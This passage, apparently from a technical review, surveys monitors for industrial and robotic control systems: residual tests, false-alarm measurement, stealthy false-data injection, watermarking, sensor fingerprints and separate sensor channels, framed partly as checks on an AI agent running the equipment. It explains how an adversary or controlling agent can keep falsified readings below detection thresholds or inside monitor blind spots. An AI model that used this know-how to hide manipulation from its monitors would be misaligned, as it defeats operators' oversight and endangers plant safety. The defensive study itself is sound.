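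Choi and colleagues tested 11 combinations of vehicle and control software, some on four real vehicles and the rest in simulators. They simulated attacks in software by falsifying sensor readings, replacing motor signals and altering control settings. The monitors raised no alarms in 20 normal missions per vehicle and caught every attack, taking 0.2 seconds on average. The slowest detection they describe on a real vehicle took 1.1 seconds, in an attack that altered a control setting and made a drone gradually lose its balance. The monitors added less than 2.3% to the control program's running time.

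These perfect scores are probably partly because the attacks were large. In a test that varied the size, even a "10%" attack replaced the drone's roll, or sideways tilt, with a random value of up to 36 degrees either way. Each model is also specific to one vehicle and one control program. A model fitted to a drone running one program predicted the same drone's behavior badly when the drone ran another.

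Quinonez and colleagues tried to improve on this method by replacing the linear model with the standard nonlinear equations of motion for a four-rotor drone. They fitted unknowns such as the drone's mass and rotor thrust from flight data. They also replaced the fixed window with a cumulative-sum test, because a window that keeps resetting can discard the evidence of a weak attack before it adds up.

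Quinonez and colleagues compared the two methods on a drone. Their method caught nearly all attacks with a false-alarm rate below 2%, while the linear method needed a rate of about 40% to do the same. Choi and colleagues had reported zero false alarms for the linear method, but with different attacks and vehicles. Because of those differences, and because Quinonez and colleagues ran the comparison themselves, it doesn't settle how the linear method would perform elsewhere. Their explanation is that a linear model's larger errors require a higher threshold, which would matter little against the violent attacks in the earlier tests. Their monitor used about 5% of processor time on the drone and about 2% on a small self-driving car.

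Wind can make both models' predictions wrong. Choi and colleagues found that prediction errors stayed small in winds of up to 25 metres a second, which is storm force, and rose sharply at 30. In simulations by Quinonez and colleagues, a sudden gust caused false alarms. The drone's controller changed the motor commands to counter the wind, and the model, which did not include wind, predicted movement that did not happen. Adding readings from a wind sensor to the model removed the false alarms. An unmetered tap on a water tank is also missing from the model's inputs, but it can hide an attack instead of causing a false alarm.

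Gradual changes remain a problem in more recent work. *Stability-Drift Early Warning for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Degradation Attacks* (2025) notes that residual detectors on drones respond well to a sudden offset in a sensor, but can go a long time without raising an alarm when a reading drifts slowly. *UAV-SEAD* (2026), a dataset of errors in drones' estimates of their own state, describes two newer kinds of monitor. One refits its model of a fixed-wing aircraft during flight. The other, the Adaptive Drone Anomaly Monitor, combines residuals and control signals with data about the environment, which may help with wind. Refitting helps a model follow changing conditions, but it could also fit the model to a slow attack, as happened when the refitted equations stopped raising alarms during SWaT's nine-hour attack.

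All these results depend on where the check runs. Choi and colleagues assume that attackers work from outside and cannot reach the control program, which contains the check. Quinonez and colleagues also focus on external attacks, but say that if the vehicle's own software were compromised, the monitor would have to take its data directly from each sensor and be the only module allowed to send commands to the motors. The same separation is needed when an AI agent controls the vehicle's software. Even then, a model of how the vehicle responds to its targets doesn't show whether the agent chose a sensible destination.

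### Counting false alarms

A monitor that runs one test a second runs 86,400 tests a day, so even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce about 86 false alarms a day, or one every 17 minutes. If the plant suffered one real attack a year, its operators would face more than 31,000 false alarms for each real one. People commit the base-rate fallacy when they judge an alarm by the test's error rate and forget how rare the event is.

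Urbina and colleagues therefore measure the expected time between false alarms. They estimate it by running the monitor on data from normal operation and dividing the length of the recording by the number of alarms. Operators can use this figure directly, and it reflects how often the monitor tests. The same 0.1% would mean between one and two false alarms a day if the monitor tested once a minute. A rate per decision is also hard to define for a stateful test, which at any step can classify the process as normal, raise an alarm or continue collecting data.

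For the water level in one SWaT tank, they considered a threshold that gave a false alarm every 170 minutes, or about eight a day, to be tolerable. If 40 sensors each had a similar test and their false alarms were independent, the control room would get one about every four minutes. The 170-minute figure is rough because it comes from eight hours of normal operation, which is enough for only about three false alarms. The drone monitor's false-alarm rate of just under 2% also looks worse when expressed as the time between alarms. If the rate applies to each test, one test a second would produce a false alarm roughly every 50 seconds.

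Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more attacks go undetected. Lengthening the window had the same effect in the tests by Choi and colleagues, because it spread a short burst of error over more time. For a tripwire that shuts down equipment, an operator could decide how many false shutdowns a year are acceptable, set the threshold to match, and then check which attacks the monitor still catches.

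### Weak evidence in published evaluations

After their pH demonstration, Urbina and colleagues launched several random attacks, and the stateful test caught them all. They did not take this as proof of a good monitor, because it is very easy to create attacks that a monitor can detect. A detection rate measured on a fixed list of attacks is weak evidence of how well the monitor would detect an attacker who knows the model and the threshold.

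Where a monitor is tested also affects what the test can show. Records from a working plant give the most realistic count of false alarms, but researchers can't attack the plant to see what its monitor would miss. They can launch any attack in a simulation, but the noise is artificial, so the false-alarm count is doubtful. A test plant falls in between because researchers can attack it, but some attacks would break its equipment. Urbina and colleagues found no earlier work that had used all three.

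*SoK* (Lamberts, Pennekamp and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 609 papers, published up to 2021, that proposed intrusion detectors for industrial systems, including detectors that use network traffic as well as those that use physical readings. The papers used 1.3 datasets on average, and 509 of them used only one. Only a third used any public dataset, which makes most of the results hard to reproduce. Two datasets, SWaT and a recording from a miniature gas pipeline, appeared in a fifth of the papers, so a method may do well because it suits those two systems. SWaT's attacks also happened only once each, so catching one doesn't show that a monitor would catch it reliably.

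The choice of measures is a further weakness. Of the measures in the papers, 89.8% score each data point separately and ignore time, which gives long attacks far more weight than short ones. For example, Nijsse and colleagues' extra rules caught a larger share of attack readings, but most of the increase came from SWaT's longest attack. Such measures also treat an alarm that continues while the plant recovers from an attack the same as one that sounds when there has been no attack. Detection time matters a great deal to an operator who wants to stop a tank overflowing, but only 48 papers reported it.

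Lamberts and colleagues found 157 papers that presented their results only in descriptions or graphs, with no quantitative measure. Other papers reported recall, the share of attack data that the detector flagged, but a detector that flagged everything would have perfect recall. At least a fifth of the papers that reported recall gave no measure of how the detector handled normal data.

Most evaluations also count only attacks. Abshari and Sridhar (2025), in *Cyber-Physical Systems Security*, criticize surveys of the field for neglecting ordinary failures such as software bugs and drifting sensors. They cite the 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States and Canada, which began with a software bug and operator error and cut power to more than 50 million people. They add that telling an attack from a fault is often impractical while a plant is running. A security study may therefore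 count an alarm caused by a worn sensor as false, even though the operator needed to know about the sensor. Someone testing a monitor for an AI agent should record such alarms separately, because they take up the operator's time but are not mistakes.

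## How much harm fits inside the limits of a check

In the pH demonstration, the stateful test that Urbina and colleagues used detected 100% of attacks. The same test detects 0% of attacks by an adaptive adversary, who knows the check and its threshold and stays below it. Neither rate measures how acidic the plant's water could become before anyone noticed.

Researchers usually compare detectors by running the same attacks against a range of thresholds and plotting the share caught against the false alarm rate. An adaptive adversary responds to a lower threshold with a smaller manipulation, so the share caught is zero at every threshold. But a smaller manipulation does less harm, and Urbina and colleagues proposed measuring that harm directly.

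### Harm per minute and time between false alarms

The measure compares two quantities: the most that an undetected adversary can shift a chosen variable, such as the pH or the water level, per unit of time, and the expected time between false alarms. Raising the threshold makes false alarms rarer but allows more harm, so each monitor has a curve of possible harm against time between false alarms. One monitor is better than another if it allows less harm for the same time between false alarms. Instead of the shift in the variable, engineers can measure whatever harm matters at their plant, such as spoiled product or the error that remains when the attack ends.

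The adversary in these tests has already compromised a sensor or an actuator and knows the monitor's model, test and threshold. Most real attackers would know less, so the results are close to a worst case for the parts the adversary controls.

A monitor that never raises an alarm can still limit harm, because the adversary has to keep the readings close to its predictions. How close depends on the test. Take a stateless test with a threshold of 0.5 and a cumulative-sum test with *δ* = 0.2 and *τ* = 1, as in the earlier example, and suppose that each prediction starts from the previous reading, so that small errors add up. Over 100 readings, the residuals can total almost 50 without triggering the stateless test. With the cumulative test, *n* readings without an alarm must satisfy:

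|*r*(1)| + |*r*(2)| + … + |*r*(*n*)| ≤ *τ* + *n* × *δ*

For 100 readings the limit is 21, of which *δ* contributes 20. Doubling *τ* would make false alarms rarer and raise the limit only to 22. Urbina and colleagues found this pattern in their recording from the large American water facility. Once the cumulative score had reached its threshold, a higher threshold gave the adversary almost no extra room, whereas in the stateless test it gave the adversary more room at every reading.

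Improving the model is one way to reduce undetected harm, because a more accurate model has smaller residuals in normal operation and so allows a smaller *δ*.

### Acidity and overflow at the water plant

For the acidity stage of SWaT, Urbina and colleagues compared three models, each with a stateful test. One was a larger version of the linear model from their demonstration, and the other two were nonlinear models of different sizes. They ran ten undetected attacks that lasted about four minutes each. With the linear model or the smaller nonlinear one, an adversary could push the pH below the damaging level of 5 in less than three minutes. With the larger nonlinear model, this took more than five minutes, but none of the models prevented it given enough time.

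The best model therefore gave the operators a few extra minutes, which would help only if something else, such as a second pH probe, revealed the problem in that time. But it did so at settings that produced a false alarm about every two minutes or more often, which no control room would tolerate. A usable threshold would probably give them less time.

The results were better for the water tank, where the mass balance predicts the level accurately and the tank has spare height. Its controller closes the inlet when the level reading reaches 0.8 metres, and the tank overflows at 1.1 metres, so an adversary has to hide 30 centimetres of water to cause a spill. Urbina and colleagues ran 20 undetected attacks averaging 40 minutes. With a stateless test, the adversary could spill a large amount of water unless the threshold was so low that it caused many false alarms. With a stateful test set for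 one false alarm in about 170 minutes, the hidden water never reached 30 centimetres in the attacks they tried, though they did not try every possible attack.

The 30 centimetres come from the tank, not the monitor. If the operators closed the inlet at 0.7 metres, an adversary would have to hide 40 centimetres, and the same monitor would have a wider margin for detecting it. Physical slack like this can make up for a weak check.

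The researchers had no equations for the process at the American facility, so they looked for signals that moved together and found 4,310 significantly correlated pairs. They took one almost perfectly correlated pair and simulated undetected ten-minute attacks. With either kind of test, a model that used both signals allowed less deviation than a model that used only one. This result assumes that the adversary controls only one signal of the pair.

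### Sensors, actuators and the controller

Undetected attacks on SWaT's pumps would have damaged them, so Urbina and colleagues studied attacks on actuators in a simulated power grid instead. The grid's frequency must stay near 60 hertz, and a sudden deviation of more than half a hertz can ruin generators. The adversary controlled the equipment that regulates the frequency, while the monitor received the proper commands and the true frequency. State-space models, which use the commands, limited the deviation to roughly a tenth of what autoregressive models allowed.

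A corrupted actuator is harder to hide than a corrupted sensor, partly because the adversary has to predict how the process will respond, and a wrong guess can set off the alarm. In a power grid, the response is harder to predict because millions of consumers also change the frequency by using more or less electricity. The simulated adversary knew future demand exactly, which even the grid's own controller doesn't, so the simulation probably overstates what a real adversary could do by corrupting actuators.

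The harm also depended on the type of controller. With a proportional controller, which corrects in proportion to the current error, the adversary could hold the frequency well away from 60 hertz for as long as the attack lasted. A proportional-integral controller, which also responds to the error accumulated over time, brought the frequency back to 60 hertz, and the adversary could stay undetected only by reducing the manipulation to zero. The temporary deviation could still be large, and neither controller reduced the lasting effect of false sensor readings. Grid operators also can't simply install proportional-integral control at every generator, because several such controllers working in parallel can make the grid unstable.

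A limit measured with a conventional controller therefore doesn't carry over to an AI agent that replaces it. Someone would have to measure the limit again with the agent in control. The difference between sensors and actuators is also a reason to let an agent send commands but not recalibrate or relay the readings the monitor uses.

### False readings that describe a possible state

In all these tests the false data changed the residuals, but not enough to trigger an alarm. Some false data does not change them at all. A consistency check triggers an alarm only when the readings are too far from every state the system could be in, so it cannot detect false readings that together describe a possible state.

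Power engineers had long known that some measurement errors escape their checks for this reason. Liu, Ning and Reiter showed in 2009 that an adversary could exploit this (recounted in Dán and Sandberg, 2010, *Stealth Attacks and Protection Schemes for State Estimators in Power Systems*). Urbina and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which an adversary who controls every sensor and actuator can drive a plant to any unsafe condition while the residuals show only noise.

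The usual defence is to protect some of the meters from the adversary. A grid's control centre collects far more readings than it needs to work out the state of the grid. *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* (Bobba, Rogers and colleagues, 2010) proved that protecting a set of "basic measurements" is necessary and sufficient to detect such false data. A basic set contains just enough independent readings to determine the whole state. If those readings are true, a false reading anywhere else conflicts with them.

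The size of a basic set equals the number of unknown quantities in the state, which can be several hundred in a large grid, according to *Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks* (2013). Dán and Sandberg found a cheaper arrangement. All the readings from a substation pass through one unit, so an operator who secures that unit protects several meters at once. They calculated the minimum number of meters, and a sufficient number of substations, for two standard test networks:

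| Network | Meters in total | Meters to protect | Substations in total | Substations to protect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 54 | 13 | 14 | 4 |
| Larger | 490 | 117 | 118 | 34 |

The choice of substations matters as well as the number. In the smaller network, protecting a different set of four also put every other substation next to a protected one on the map, but it left a gap. Partial protection helped little against an adversary who could take over whole substations, because even when protection was almost complete, the easiest remaining attacks required taking over only a few. A larger network was not inherently safer. For most readings in both networks, an adversary could falsify the reading and keep the data consistent by altering only six others.

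*Graphical Methods* also warns that securing meters in a random order can leave much of the grid's state exposed until the installation is nearly done. In the smaller network, Dán and Sandberg's step-by-step methods improved protection along the way and still finished with the minimum 13 meters.

Dán and Sandberg have encryption in mind, which stops an outsider from altering a message on its way to the control centre. It would not stop an AI agent that held the keys or someone who tampered with the meter itself.

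### Trusted readings around a learned controller

In *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, Al-Eryani (2026) applies the same reasoning to a monitor that supervises a learned controller. The controller balances the load between cells in a mobile network, and the monitor decides when to hand over to a simpler, verified controller. Many of the monitor's readings come from phones, which an adversary can easily own.

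Suppose the adversary can falsify *q* of the channels that carry readings. Al-Eryani proves that, even without noise, the monitor can guarantee safety and avoid needless handovers only if the readings left after removing any 2*q* channels would still determine whether the network is safe. Better instruments and more computing power don't remove this limit. Three thermometers in one tank meet the condition for one false reading because the two correct ones agree, whereas a disagreement between only two thermometers doesn't show which is wrong.

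In a model network of six cells, three trusted counters inside the base stations, which phones cannot falsify, raised the number of false channels the monitor could tolerate from two to six, which was every channel that came from phones. Giving the monitor less to track also helped. With fewer trusted counters, it could tolerate one false channel if it had to track every cell, but three if safety depended only on the total load. When engineers fit the model to recorded data, an error of a fraction of a percent in the model could change the count threefold.

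Without enough trusted readings, a monitor can still hand over control whenever any state that fits the readings would be dangerous. In the noiseless case this keeps the network safe. But an adversary who can push the network towards its limits can force a handover at will, so the operator has to accept interruptions in exchange for safety. Al-Eryani also concludes that a monitor that checks only agents' messages can't tolerate even one false channel, however well it detects honest faults, because all its channels are within the adversary's reach.

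### Learned detectors and mined rules

In tests, false data has made rules mined from data miss more attacks or flag normal operation as an attack. Maiti, Yoong and colleagues tested a checker for SWaT in *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks on Data-Driven Invariant Checkers for Cyber-Physical Systems*. It mines rules from normal logs, much as Feng and colleagues' program does. Before any manipulation, it caught 94% of attack records and classified 98% of all records correctly. Four kinds of false data designed to resemble normal operation reduced the share of attack records caught, to 88% in the worst case. A fifth kind, which changed the states of a pair of pumps, made the checker flag more than 99% of normal records and reduced its overall accuracy to 38%. Operators who faced that many false alarms would probably switch the checker off, which would also help an adversary.

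Maiti and colleagues then used the axiomatic method described earlier to write nine rules from the plant's design. These rules caught the four kinds of false data that the mined rules had missed. They also raised no false alarms over the pumps, because the design allows either pump to run, but they did not detect tampering with the pumps.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because the researchers wrote the rules after choosing the attacks, with the targeted devices in mind, and tested them on artificial records that they had labelled using the same rules. They also acknowledge that design-based rules miss attacks on devices that are in different stages and have no functional link. The result still supports using both kinds of rule, since a log may lack a normal state that the design permits.

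Detectors that learn how readings from many sensors vary together have a related weakness. *Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors* (Chebolu, Mallick and colleagues, 2026) measures how much evidence a detector receives for each unit of harm. It uses data from a hydraulic test rig with 17 sensors, where separate models judge the condition of parts such as the cooler and the pump. One detector flagged 82.8% of random corruptions of a single sensor. The paper also considers adversaries who control one to four sensors and want to change one of the models' judgements. In 64.7% of these cases, some small change would shift the judgement without, to a first approximation, affecting the detector.

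That detector compared the sensors in only eight ways. A version that made at most four comparisons was blind in at least 98.9% of the cases, and one that made all 85 was blind in none. Chebolu and colleagues also attacked the complete system, because a blind spot does not guarantee that an attack will succeed. In 94 of 680 test cases, they obtained a false healthy verdict without triggering an alarm. Two neural-network detectors had no complete blind spots, but 24 to 39 of 128 combinations of sensors and judgements were still vulnerable in each trial.

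Defenders can use the measure to decide which sensors to verify first. Checking cases in the order it ranked them found a median of four real failures in the first ten checks, compared with none in random order. However, simply ranking cases by how strongly the sensors affected the judgement did about as well. In a separate test on crop data, six of the 31 possible combinations of data sources had a harmful blind spot. A direct check on the fertiliser figures reduced these to two, and another on the planted area removed them all. Protecting meters in a power grid has the same effect.

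Physical relations can also expose concealment that learned detectors miss. In *PIA* (Mohammadi Ruzbahani, Yazdinejad and Karimipour, 2026), a language model wrote a detector for a water distribution network. The model proposed relations, such as the flow a pump should produce at a given pressure, and tested each on normal data. The resulting detector was a fixed list of about twenty formulas that ran without the language model. On seven test attacks, it flagged 87% of the hours under attack, while the best of six statistical and neural-network detectors flagged 35%. The two had a similar share of correct alarms.

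The difference came from the four attacks that hid their effects behind replayed or shifted readings. The learned detectors flagged most attacks at the start and then stopped, and none kept its alarm on for more than 36% of any concealed attack. The physical formulas flagged between 82% and 99% of each. Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues explain that daily demand and pump switching dominate the learned detectors' model of normal operation, so a moderate false offset hardly stands out. The pressures at two neighbouring stations on the same pipe normally differ very little, so the same offset is large by comparison.

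The formulas flagged only 19% of one attack, which altered a tank's level reading on the way to the controller while the level reported to the monitor stayed in its normal range. The attacks came from an existing benchmark, and nobody had adapted them to these formulas, so the 87% doesn't show how much harm an adversary who had read the formulas could do.

### Using the limit in design and operation

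If some attacks will always pass, engineers can design the detector to limit what those attacks achieve. *False Data-Injection Attack Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) calculates which states undetected attacks could reach and uses the result to choose the detector's settings. According to *Stealthy bias injection attack detection based on Kullback-Leibler divergence* (2026), relatively few studies account for stealthy attacks when designing the detector, and most treat false data as an ordinary anomaly.

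The same calculation can run while the plant operates and give an early warning. *Grounds for Suspicion* (Azzam, Pasquale and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that assesses whether an undetected attack, if one were under way, could soon cause damage, rather than trying to detect the attack. It starts from the estimated state of the plant and calculates how far the true state could differ without triggering the existing detector. It then predicts the plant's course over the next 15 minutes and checks whether any of those possible states would be unsafe. The warning level rises as more of them become unsafe and as the danger gets closer in time.

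The system was tested on a simulated chemical plant with two attacks that slowly falsified sensor readings. In one, the liquid in a reactor rose until it overflowed. The most serious warning came about 19 hours before the damage, but 18 hours after the attack began. In the other, pressure built up in the reactor, and the warning came about 13 hours before the damage. The plant was lowering the pressure at the time, so a system that measured only the distance to the safety limit would have shown the plant moving away from danger.

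These warnings mean that the plant is in a condition where a hidden attack could succeed, which can be true when nobody is attacking. In the first test, a lower-level warning was on most of the time before the attack began. Azzam and colleagues suggest that operators respond to lower-level warnings by collecting logs from the equipment, and save stronger measures, such as switching to a trusted backup controller, for serious warnings. They did not measure how often serious warnings would occur when nobody is attacking the plant, which an operator would need to know before letting a serious warning trigger a shutdown.

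The calculation also needs a model of the plant, and Azzam and colleagues used a linear one. *Risk Assessment for Nonlinear Cyber-Physical Systems under Stealth Attacks* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to nonlinear systems and applies it to an automated warehouse. The paper compares the states an undetected attack could reach with a map of the warehouse's risks, and uses the overlap to calculate a risk value that changes as the system runs.

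## Test signals, noise patterns and independent sensors

Readings that agree with one another can still be false, so defenders try to make convincing false readings harder to produce. They can add a small random signal to the commands and check that the readings respond to it. They can learn the noise that a real sensor or process leaves in its readings, which invented readings tend to lack. They can also measure the same quantity with a second sensor that the agent cannot reach.

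### A random signal in the command

In a replay attack, such as Stuxnet's, the adversary substitutes recorded readings for live ones. *Secure Control Against Replay Attacks* compares this to intruders playing back old security video. The recorded readings are genuine, so they are consistent with physical laws, and they may also fit the current commands. If a plant is running steadily and its controller receives old readings, it issues much the same commands as it did when they were recorded, so the monitor's predictions match the replayed readings.

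Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed physical watermarking in 2009 to expose such recordings. A guard who doubted a video feed could switch a lamp on and off at random moments and see whether the picture changed. In a plant, the defender adds a small random amount *φ*(*k*) to the controller's command *u*(*k*) at each time step and sends the sum to the actuator:

command sent = *u*(*k*) + *φ*(*k*)

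The monitor knows *φ* and includes it in its prediction, so the residuals in normal operation are no larger than before. During a replay, however, the readings contain the plant's response to an older random signal, *φ*′. Aftabi, Hanchate and colleagues (2025), in *DynaMark*, show that if the plant was working in much the same way during the recording, the residual is approximately:

*r* = *e* + *b*(*φ*′ − *φ*)

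Here *e* is the ordinary prediction error and *b* is the effect of one unit of command on the next reading. If *e* has variance *σ*² and both random signals have variance *s*², the replay raises the residual's variance from *σ*² to *σ*² + 2*b*²*s*².

Suppose a level sensor's prediction errors have a standard deviation of 1 millimetre and the watermark typically moves the level by another millimetre. If a stateless test raises an alarm whenever an error exceeds 3 millimetres in either direction, and the noise is bell-shaped, about one normal reading in 370 triggers a false alarm. During a replay, about one reading in 12 triggers an alarm. Halving the watermark's strength would lower that rate to one in 70, and doubling it would raise the rate to almost one in three.

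### What the signal costs and what it misses

A stronger watermark also disturbs the plant more. Engineers often score a controller by a weighted sum of its squared deviations from the target and its squared control effort, where lower is better. In *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems*, Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues demonstrated a watermark on a simulated system of four water tanks and two pumps, accepting a 30% increase in this score and a 5% chance of a false alarm at each test. *On the invariance of risk-sensitive LQR gain under input randomization* (2026) describes the usual design problem as choosing the strength that maximizes the chance of detection within a set limit on performance loss. *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) also weighs detection against performance loss, but for nonlinear systems, and adds the signal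 without redesigning the controller.

Watermarking needs a good model of how the plant responds, and the adversary must not be able to read the random signal as the defender sends it. Even then, a watermark tests only whether readings are live. If a level sensor has drifted 10 centimetres low, its readings still rise and fall with the pump, so it passes. More generally, Weerakkody and colleagues state that watermarking fails when the error an adversary introduces does not depend on the defender's commands.

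Researchers disagree somewhat about whether watermarks catch adversaries who know the plant's model. Rubio-Hernán, De Cicco and García-Alfaro, in *Revisiting a Watermark Based Detection Scheme to Handle Cyber Physical Attacks*, find that the original watermark scheme catches adversaries who only record data but not those who also learn the model. Weerakkody and colleagues cite work in which watermarks caught some adversaries who had learned the model, so the result depends on how the adversary uses it.

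In *Secure Control of Networked Cyber-Physical Systems*, Satchidanandan and Kumar extended the idea from recordings to a sensor that may report any false value. They considered a linear plant with one command and one reading. The actuator adds a random signal that the sensor does not know, then tests whether the reported readings have the right statistical relation to it. Satchidanandan and Kumar conclude that a malicious sensor cannot add significant distortion without exposing itself. Guarantees of this type concern the average over a very long run, but a working monitor has to decide from limited data. According to *A Survey of Cybersecurity of Digital Manufacturing* (2020), researchers have since tried the method on a real autonomous vehicle.

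Keeping the test signal secret is harder when the suspect is the agent in control. The device that adds the signal has to sit between the agent and the actuator, where the agent cannot inspect it. But an agent that receives live readings also receives the plant's response to the signal. If the monitor gets its readings only through that agent, the response proves that the agent has live data, but not that it passed the data on unchanged.

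### Watermarks that change strength

A fixed watermark is a poor compromise for a machine whose behaviour changes as it works. Aftabi and colleagues trained a program to adjust the watermark's strength, keeping it weak in normal operation and strengthening it as the estimated probability of an attack rises. They tested it on an emulator of a Siemens machine-tool controller, with the alarm set to give one false alarm per 200 tests. The alarm went off one time step after the start of every replay. A strong fixed watermark also allowed fast detection but disturbed normal operation more, while a weak one made detection slow and unreliable. A simple rule that raised the strength in proportion to the estimated probability also did worse, because its signal started out too weak to produce the evidence needed to raise the estimate.

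On a real stepper motor, the estimated probability of an attack reached 1 within five samples of a replay starting. In a simulation of that motor, the method from *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design* (2019), which assumes that the plant's behaviour stays fixed, settled on signals too weak for reliable detection. The developers ran this comparison themselves, on a motor that switched between speeds and so suited their own method. They say that each new process needs its own tuning and a simulator built from records of normal operation.

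Some of the same researchers later applied a watermark to a simulated robot arm that uses camera images to reach for a target while avoiding a moving human arm (Parameshwaran, Aftabi and colleagues, 2026, *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers*). No equation predicts the next image, so they trained one neural network to compress each image into 64 numbers and another to predict how those numbers change after a command. The monitor compares the predicted numbers with those computed from the images it receives.

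The detector caught none of 30 replays without a watermark. With a watermark, it detected 29 of 30 after they began, with a median delay of 1.23 seconds. In the remaining run, it raised alarms both before and after the replay started. It also raised an alarm in 6 of 30 runs without an attack, which is a high false-alarm rate for a working robot.

In a separate test, the monitor's alarm triggered a controlled stop. The robot came within 3 centimetres of the human arm in 20 of 30 replays without the stop and in none with it, although two of the 30 stops came before the attack had started. The stopping program used the robot's joint and speed sensors instead of the camera, and the researchers assumed those sensors were trustworthy. If an adversary could falsify them too, the robot would have no reliable basis for stopping.

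### Noise that identifies a sensor or process

A fingerprint check uses noise already present in the sensor readings, so it does not disturb the plant. Ahmed, Zhou and Mathur explain in *Noise matters* that small manufacturing flaws give each sensor its own pattern of noise, and that the process it measures adds more. In steady operation, the residuals consist mostly of this noise. A program summarises the noise, including how it varies over time and which frequencies it contains, and learns which summary belongs to which sensor. If later readings attributed to a sensor don't match its noise pattern, the monitor raises an alarm.

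Ahmed, Ochoa and colleagues (2018), in *NoisePrint*, tested this on SWaT and WADI and identified many of the sensors with more than 90% accuracy. The method also detected SWaT attacks designed never to trigger an ordinary statistical test, because even small residuals can have an unnatural pattern. An accuracy of 90% would still be low for a live alarm.

Ahmed, Prakash and colleagues (2020), in *Process Skew*, fingerprinted the process instead of the sensor. No pipe or pump performs exactly as designed. The first tank in SWaT should fill at 2.54 cubic metres an hour but fills slightly faster, so over 500 seconds the measured level rises about 3.5 millimetres more than the level calculated from the design.

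The method works in these steps:

1. The monitor uses the valve and pump states to work out whether a tank is filling, emptying or doing both.
2. It predicts the level from the design flow rates and records how far the measured level departs from the prediction.
3. It fits a straight line to the accumulated departures, which smooths out the sensor's noise. The slope of the line is the process skew.
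4. It feeds the skew from each run into a cumulative-sum test and raises an alarm when the values stray too far from their usual average.

The researchers measured eight such processes in three of SWaT's stages during seven days of normal operation, and set thresholds to keep false alarms below 5%, which gave rates between 2.5% and 4.7%. They then tested the monitor on the four-day attack recording, leaving out attacks on chemical sensors. It caught every attack they included (25 according to the text, although the results add up to 26). False alarm rates ranged from 0.9% to 10.7% across the processes, and 70 of 1,347 normal runs set off an alarm, or about 17 a day.

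None of the adversaries in the attack recording was trying to imitate the skew. Another attack in the study kept a level sensor's residuals within an ordinary detector's limits, and the skew exposed it, but that adversary knew about the ordinary detector and not about the skew. The check is also slow, because a tank yields one skew per run and the first tank had only about 30 filling runs a day. An adversary who falsifies the valve and pump states can also make the monitor compare a run with the wrong fingerprint.

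*Process Skew* does not cover replay attacks, because a recording preserves the skew. A recording also preserves a sensor's noise. Watermarks therefore complement fingerprints, since a watermark can expose a genuine recording played at the wrong time, while a fingerprint can expose values that never came from the sensor.

A useful fingerprint has to be unique and stable, as *CPU-Auth* (2026) notes for computer hardware, but time alone can change one. *Characterizing and Mitigating the Effects of Device Temperature on RF Fingerprinting Accuracy* (2026) found that identification of radio transmitters became much less accurate at temperatures missing from the training data, and added temperature readings to the system to compensate. A water sensor may have similar trouble as it ages or gets dirty. An attacker may also imitate a known device, which *To See or Not to See* (2025), a survey of device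 fingerprinting, treats as a standard threat.

*A PUF-Based Security Framework for Fault and Intrusion Detection* (Oun, Das and colleagues, 2026) tests a hardware version of the fingerprint, using a simulated chip whose tiny manufacturing variations produce responses that are hard to copy. The chip's responses to a water tank's level signal served as the fingerprint, and a second check looked for unusually large changes in recent readings. The system flagged all 12 faults and attacks that the researchers introduced, and wrongly flagged 72 of 286,281 samples in just over five hours of normal operation. But its output code shows that the change check raised the alarm each time, while the fingerprint check still reported a match. The experiment therefore shows that a simple limit on sudden changes works, but leaves open whether the fingerprint is useful.

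### A sensor on its own channel

Another weakness of the system built by Oun and colleagues is that it reads the sensor's value from the controller's memory and writes its verdict back to the same memory. A compromised controller could change both the value and the verdict, so the operator would see a false reading marked as genuine.

An independent measurement avoids this by using a separate sensor with its own path to the monitor. The agent must not be able to write to that path, or it could replace the evidence. It should not be able to read the path either, because if it knew the second sensor's readings, it could keep its false reports just inside the permitted difference or wait until the sensor was out of service.

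Suppose a tank has two level sensors that send their readings over a network the agent administers. The water is at 1 metre, but anyone who can alter messages on the network can make both readings show 0.6 metres. A monitor that compares the two readings would then detect no discrepancy. Adding eight more sensors on the same network would not help, because their readings could be altered in the same way.

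Sharing a network limits how much extra sensors help, as an example with invented probabilities illustrates. Suppose each sensor has a 1% chance a year of giving a false reading from its own fault, and an outsider has a 0.5% chance of taking over the network. With one sensor, the chance of an undetected false reading is about 1.5%. A second sensor on the same network lowers it to 0.51%, even if two faulty sensors always agree, but adding more sensors cannot bring it below 0.5%. If the second sensor has its own equally secure network, the chance falls to about 0.02%. The gap between shared and separate networks is far wider for an agent that already administers the shared one, because it doesn't need to break in.

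Where a fully separate channel is impractical, equipment that changes its behaviour in a secret way may partly replace it. Weerakkody and colleagues propose attaching an extra subsystem, with its own sensors, to the plant. The subsystem's behaviour depends on the plant's state and changes according to a secret random sequence. They assume that an adversary can read and alter every channel, including the new ones. To stay hidden, the adversary would have to fake readings that match the subsystem without knowing how it is currently behaving. In their simulation of the four tanks, an adversary who knew only the general pattern of the changes was easy to detect, but one who knew the sequence shifted the water levels considerably and stayed hidden. The approach addresses some attacks that a watermark misses, but somebody has to build and maintain the extra equipment and keep the sequence away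 from the agent.

A separate channel protects a reading only after the sensor has produced it. Weerakkody and colleagues point out that encryption would not reveal that someone had warmed a temperature sensor. *Understanding the Fundamentals and Implications of Sensor Out-of-band Vulnerabilities* (2025) describes how physical interference, such as electromagnetic signals, can make sensors produce plausible but false measurements. Two identical sensors side by side may respond to the same interference or share a factory calibration error. A pressure gauge at the bottom of a tank and an ultrasonic sensor above the water are less likely to be wrong in the same way at the same time.

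## Checks based on time and speed

Timing constrains what an agent can truthfully report, even when nobody has a model of the equipment it runs. A cause comes before its effect, an action takes some minimum time, and nothing moves faster than its maximum speed.

Suppose a log shows water leaving a pump at 10:00:05 and the command to start the pump at 10:00:07. Something else may have started the pump, one of the entries may be false, or the clocks used for the two entries may differ by two seconds or more. A check on the order of events therefore needs a tolerance as large as the most the clocks could differ, and it misses any false order within that tolerance.

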